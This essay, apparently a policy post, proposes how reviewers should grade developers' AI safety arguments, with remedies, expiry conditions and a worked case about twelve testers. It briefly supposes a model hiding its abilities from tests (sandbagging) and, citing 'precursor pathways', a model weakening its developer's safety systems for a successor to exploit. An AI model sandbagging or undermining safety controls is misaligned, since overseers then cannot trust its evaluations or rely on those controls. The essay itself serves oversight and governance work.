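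Those auditors will judge controls rather than arguments. An auditor could confirm that every classifier works as designed without asking whether that makes a catastrophe unlikely. The White House later described the job more loosely, as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording might allow a broader review if a company wanted one.

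Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only in some cases, but the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of its directors, can now demand an outside audit of a risk report. According to The Next Web, it had not done so by mid-August 2026.

| Rule | What somebody has to judge | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whether a statement about risk is materially false or misleading | In force |
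| EU Code of Practice | Whether the developer has justified accepting the risk | Voluntary, but the Commission can enforce the law behind it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Whether a statement is false or misleading | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Whether controls work | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |
| Anthropic's policy | How strong the reasoning is, and whether any key claim is wrong | Voluntary, with full outside review required only in some cases |

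### Three lines instead of one grade

None of these rules tells a reviewer how to report that a conclusion is right and the argument for it is bad. The scheme below is a proposal made here and not an existing standard. Under it, a review would have three lines:

1. **Conclusion:** how probable is the conclusion, given everything the reviewer knows?
2. **Argument:** how well does the developer's document support the conclusion by itself?
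3. **Basis:** what does the reviewer's opinion of the conclusion rest on?

METR's reviews already contain much of this information in their text. The main change is that the grade for the argument would no longer depend on whether the reviewer agrees with the conclusion.

To grade the argument, the reviewer would rate each fault as if the outside evidence were absent. The reviewer imagines a reader who has only the document and whatever was generally known on the day the developer published it, and asks how much the fault would matter to that reader. The reviewer's own tests don't count, and neither does anything that people learned later. A fault is then:

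- minor, if correcting it would hardly change how well the document supports the conclusion;
- serious, if the document supports only a weaker conclusion, but one that would still justify the decision at hand;
- fatal, if what the document supports is too weak to justify the decision.

By these definitions, the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey were at least a serious fault and perhaps a fatal one, because the report alone would probably not have persuaded METR.

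The basis line should describe the evidence, give its date, and explain who can check it and what might make both it and the developer's argument fail. For METR's May review, it could have read: "We relied on our own software tests and about three months of public use. Anyone can check the public record. Most of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report. All of it would mislead us if the model were hiding its abilities." A reader could then have seen why the agreement did not count in favor of the February document.

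Because of outcome bias, reviewers should ideally grade the argument in writing before a colleague presents the outside evidence. A reviewer who already knows the model can at least write down the strongest claim the document's evidence supports, such as "below about 22%", before choosing a grade. Other people can check a figure like that more easily than the word "serious".

There is also a problem with the imaginary reader, whose reaction depends on what they believed to begin with. Someone who thinks most AI models are harmless needs less persuading. Where the evidence allows it, a reviewer can avoid this by reporting how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Twelve failures favour a success rate of one in a thousand over one in ten by a factor of

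$$\frac{0.999^{12}}{0.9^{12}} \approx 3.5$$

and over one in a hundred by a factor of only about 1.1. An optimist and a pessimist will end up with different opinions about the model, but they can agree on these factors.

Another drawback is that newspapers may report a "fatal fault" in the safety argument for a harmless model, and its developer will feel unfairly treated. Printing the conclusion line first would reduce the confusion but not remove it. Financial auditors and their clients face a similar problem when correct accounts come with an adverse opinion on controls.

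### How existing schemes compare

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, already distinguishes between checking a developer's work and testing the model afresh. "Confirmation" means checking the developer's assessment for accuracy, completeness and "soundness of reasoning". In one form of confirmation, the holistic review, the assessor follows the reasoning from the test results to the safety conclusion and looks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. "Robustness" means testing the model's safety with methods the outside assessor has chosen. Confirmation would mostly supply the argument line proposed above, and robustness testing would supply evidence for the other two lines.

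The Forum treats these as separate services that a developer may combine. It suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from dangerous thresholds, with robustness testing added for models closer to them. That is a sensible way to save money, but if the confirmation finds a bad argument, nobody will have the outside evidence to show whether it matters.

The Forum also recommends reviewing test methods early, while the developer can still change them. This would have been the easiest way to fix Anthropic's survey, because someone who read the questions before the staff answered them could have added a "<1%" option in a minute.

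Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can trust an auditor's findings. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible.

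An audit at any of these levels could find a good argument or a bad one, so a review needs to state both the level and the grade. The two are connected because some faults take more access to find than others. A member of the public can show with simple arithmetic that twelve testers can't support a figure of one in a thousand. An auditor needs the transcripts to check that all twelve failed, and needs access that doesn't depend on trusting the developer to check that no thirteenth tester succeeded and was left out. A reviewer with little access can therefore reject an argument with full confidence, but can approve one only by assuming that its premises are true.

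Brundage and colleagues also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. Such a body could compare how different reviewers grade the same document, which nobody does systematically now.

### Five remedies

The next step is to decide what should happen to the model. This table, also proposed here, matches a remedy to the conclusion and argument lines.

| Conclusion | Argument | Remedy |
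|---|---|---|
| Probable enough | No faults, or minor ones | Accept |
| Probable enough | Worse faults, which the developer can repair with evidence it already has | Accept with a deadline for repair |
| Probable enough, on strong outside evidence | Worse faults, and the repair needs new research | Accept for this model only |
| Uncertain | Any | Require a new argument |
| Probably false | Any | Refuse |

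How probable a safety argument's conclusion needs to be depends on what could go wrong. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers assess for themselves how critical a system is, considering how severe the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how easily someone could control it. A 95% chance that the conclusion is right might be enough if the danger could injure a few people, but accepting those odds would be reckless if it could kill millions.

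A deadline for repair is much like an American court's order that sends a decision back without cancelling it. The acceptance should lapse automatically if the developer misses the date, because otherwise the deadline is only a request. The date should also fall before the developer releases its next model, since the repair is mainly meant to stop the fault from carrying over.

This remedy would suit Anthropic's August report. The company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. In 24 minutes Claude produced a review that found the section largely faithful but one part "more reassuring than the full record supports", according to The Next Web. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time. It then published the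 report with the criticisms attached. Publishing them was much better than hiding them, and delaying the whole report for a few paragraphs would have helped nobody, but no one set a date for adding the missing detail.

Accepting a conclusion for one model only is meant to prevent an argument that reached the right conclusion by luck from becoming a precedent. The developer may use the model but may not cite the acceptance as approval of the argument's reasoning, and must make a new safety argument for the next model. A version with substantial further training should count as the next model, because otherwise developers could easily avoid the restriction.

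This remedy is weaker when the model works on the developer's own safety systems. Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens those systems, or people come to rely on it too much, and a more capable successor later exploits this. A reviewer who accepts only the current model may therefore also be accepting some risk from its successor. The developer can reduce that risk by having people or unrelated software check what the model changed.

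If the conclusion is uncertain, the regulator should require a new argument even when the reviewer finds no fault in the old one. A reviewer who still has doubts after reading a good argument presumably knows something that counts against it, and the developer should have to answer that. Meanwhile, the developer might use the model in a limited setting where harm would be small and easy to notice.

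Regulators should refuse a model only when the conclusion of its safety argument is probably false. If a reviewer has seen the model do something the developer says it can't do, regulators should refuse it even if the argument is well written.

Few of the bodies described above can impose all five remedies. The Commission comes closest, because it can restrict a model's access to the market. California's Attorney General can sue over what a developer has said or failed to publish, but SB 53 gives the state no power to approve models. An auditor under the White House accord can only report to the company's board, whose committee is supposed to make sure the problems get fixed. The board could adopt any of the five remedies for its own company.

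### Who may repair the argument?

The developer should repair the argument, because it knows the evidence best and has to argue well about the next model. If reviewers made the repair, they would then be checking their own work, which they should avoid just as financial auditors do.

Reviewers can't entirely avoid helping developers fix their arguments. The Frontier Model Forum finds that holistic reviews work best when reviewers and developers go back and forth, and a precise criticism often reveals the fix. For example, a developer told that "<50%" was too high for a lowest answer will know to add a lower one. A workable rule is that reviewers may describe the fault and the kind of evidence that would answer it, but may not supply the new step. If the developer copies its new argument from the reviewer's own reasons for agreeing with the conclusion, a different reviewer should grade that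 part.

The developer's influence on the review needs limits too. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing them from influencing the conclusions. A developer could point out that the survey had 16 respondents, not 15, but should not try to change the grade by arguing that a fault is minor because everyone knows the model is harmless.

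Regulators and auditors should give the repaired version its own grade and date, and keep the original grade on the record. If each repair erased the earlier grade, the record would show only good arguments from every developer, and nobody could tell which developers had produced them without help.

A developer sometimes removes a fault in its safety argument by changing the conclusion. Anthropic's threshold for AI that helps to create novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. According to The Next Web, the company has rewritten it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, the company concedes that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, since almost any useful tool is some help.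 But falling below the new threshold is a different claim from falling below the old one, so a reviewer should grade it as a new conclusion. For at least one report, the reviewer should also say how the models would have done under the old threshold.

### When should an acceptance expire?

An acceptance can go out of date even if nobody made a mistake. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and to withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

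Google DeepMind had a rule for Gemini 2.5 Pro that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, the company would assume that any model it developed before the next regular round of tests would also stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues pointed out a difficulty with relying on a safety case between rounds of tests, which is that some of the abilities that would undermine it, such as situational awareness, also make a product more useful, so the developer is actively trying to improve them. They recommend that reviewers ask how long a safety case is valid and why, and that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

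An end date and a list of conditions work best together. The conditions cover changes the developer makes to the model before the end date, and the date limits how long a broken condition can go unnoticed. During the gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers, a condition such as "the classifiers run on all traffic" would have been false for eleven months without alerting anyone. Each condition therefore needs a check that fails visibly when the condition stops holding. In Anthropic's case, someone could have sent a harmless test message through every route to the model once a week and confirmed that the classifier caught it.

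The reviewer's outside evidence can also become outdated. Months of uneventful public use are evidence about a model with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. If the developer removes a safeguard or lets the model run unsupervised for days, the old record is much weaker evidence of what will happen next.

### Grading the twelve testers

Suppose a regulator receives the document about the twelve testers before a model's release. The developer claims that fewer than one amateur in a thousand could get the model's help with a certain dangerous task. Someone who carried out the task might injure a few people, so the regulator requires only a 95% chance that the claim is true.

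The reviewer first assesses the argument using only the document. According to a footnote, one tester went home after twenty minutes. Leaving that person out raises the upper bound on the success rate from about 22% to about 24%, so the fault is minor. The sample size is a fatal fault because the document can't rule out a success rate just under 24%, which would be far too dangerous. The two-hour limit is also fatal because real users could keep trying for weeks.

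A colleague then presents the outside evidence. The regulator's staff gave the model 200 elementary multiple-choice questions about the subject, each with four possible answers. It got 52 right, about what it would get by guessing. From experience with earlier models, the reviewer had thought the developer's claim as likely to be true as false. The reviewer judges that such a low score is 40 times as likely if the claim is true, which makes the odds 40 to 1, or about 98%. The review looks like this:

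| Line | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | About 98% probable |
| Argument | Two fatal faults and one minor one. The document supports only a success rate below about 24%, and only for two-hour attempts |
| Basis | The regulator's own test of 200 questions, run after the developer wrote its document. If the model is hiding what it knows, both this test and the twelve failures are misleading |

The developer could fix the sample size by recruiting 2,995 testers, but nobody wants that. When the reviewer asks what other evidence it has, the developer says it removed the relevant material from the training data. It also has an unpublished study of older models with the same gap in their knowledge, in which 400 amateurs each had a month to get help from them and all failed. Since the evidence exists, the regulator accepts the release and gives the developer 30 days to repair the argument. Without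 that study, the regulator would have accepted only this model and told the developer to bring better evidence for the next one.

The new version arrives on time. Four hundred failures give an upper bound of

$$1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx 0.0075$$

or about one in 134, so the developer now claims only that fewer than one amateur in a hundred would succeed. This is a new conclusion and not a repair of the old one. The regulator has to decide whether the weaker claim is good enough for this task, and decides that it is. A second reviewer grades the new argument, since the first one's questions led the developer to it. The argument relies on a side-claim that the new model knows no more about the subject than the older ones did, which the developer supports with test questions of its own. The second reviewer finds only minor faults.

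The regulator accepts the new version for a year, or for less if the developer trains the model on new scientific material, connects it to a search engine, or hears of an amateur who succeeded. The developer has to repeat the 200 questions every week to detect any change in the model's knowledge.

Four months later, the developer wants to add web search. With search turned on, the model answers 150 of the 200 questions correctly. The argument depended on the model lacking this knowledge, and that premise is now false. This doesn't show that amateurs would succeed, but it leaves the conclusion uncertain for the version with search, so the regulator requires a new argument before the developer can release it.

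The developer gives a hundred amateurs a month each with the new version, and six succeed. If the true rate were one in a hundred, six or more would succeed in only about one in 1,900 such tests. The claim is therefore almost certainly false for this version, and the regulator refuses it. The version without search stays on the market because its argument still holds.
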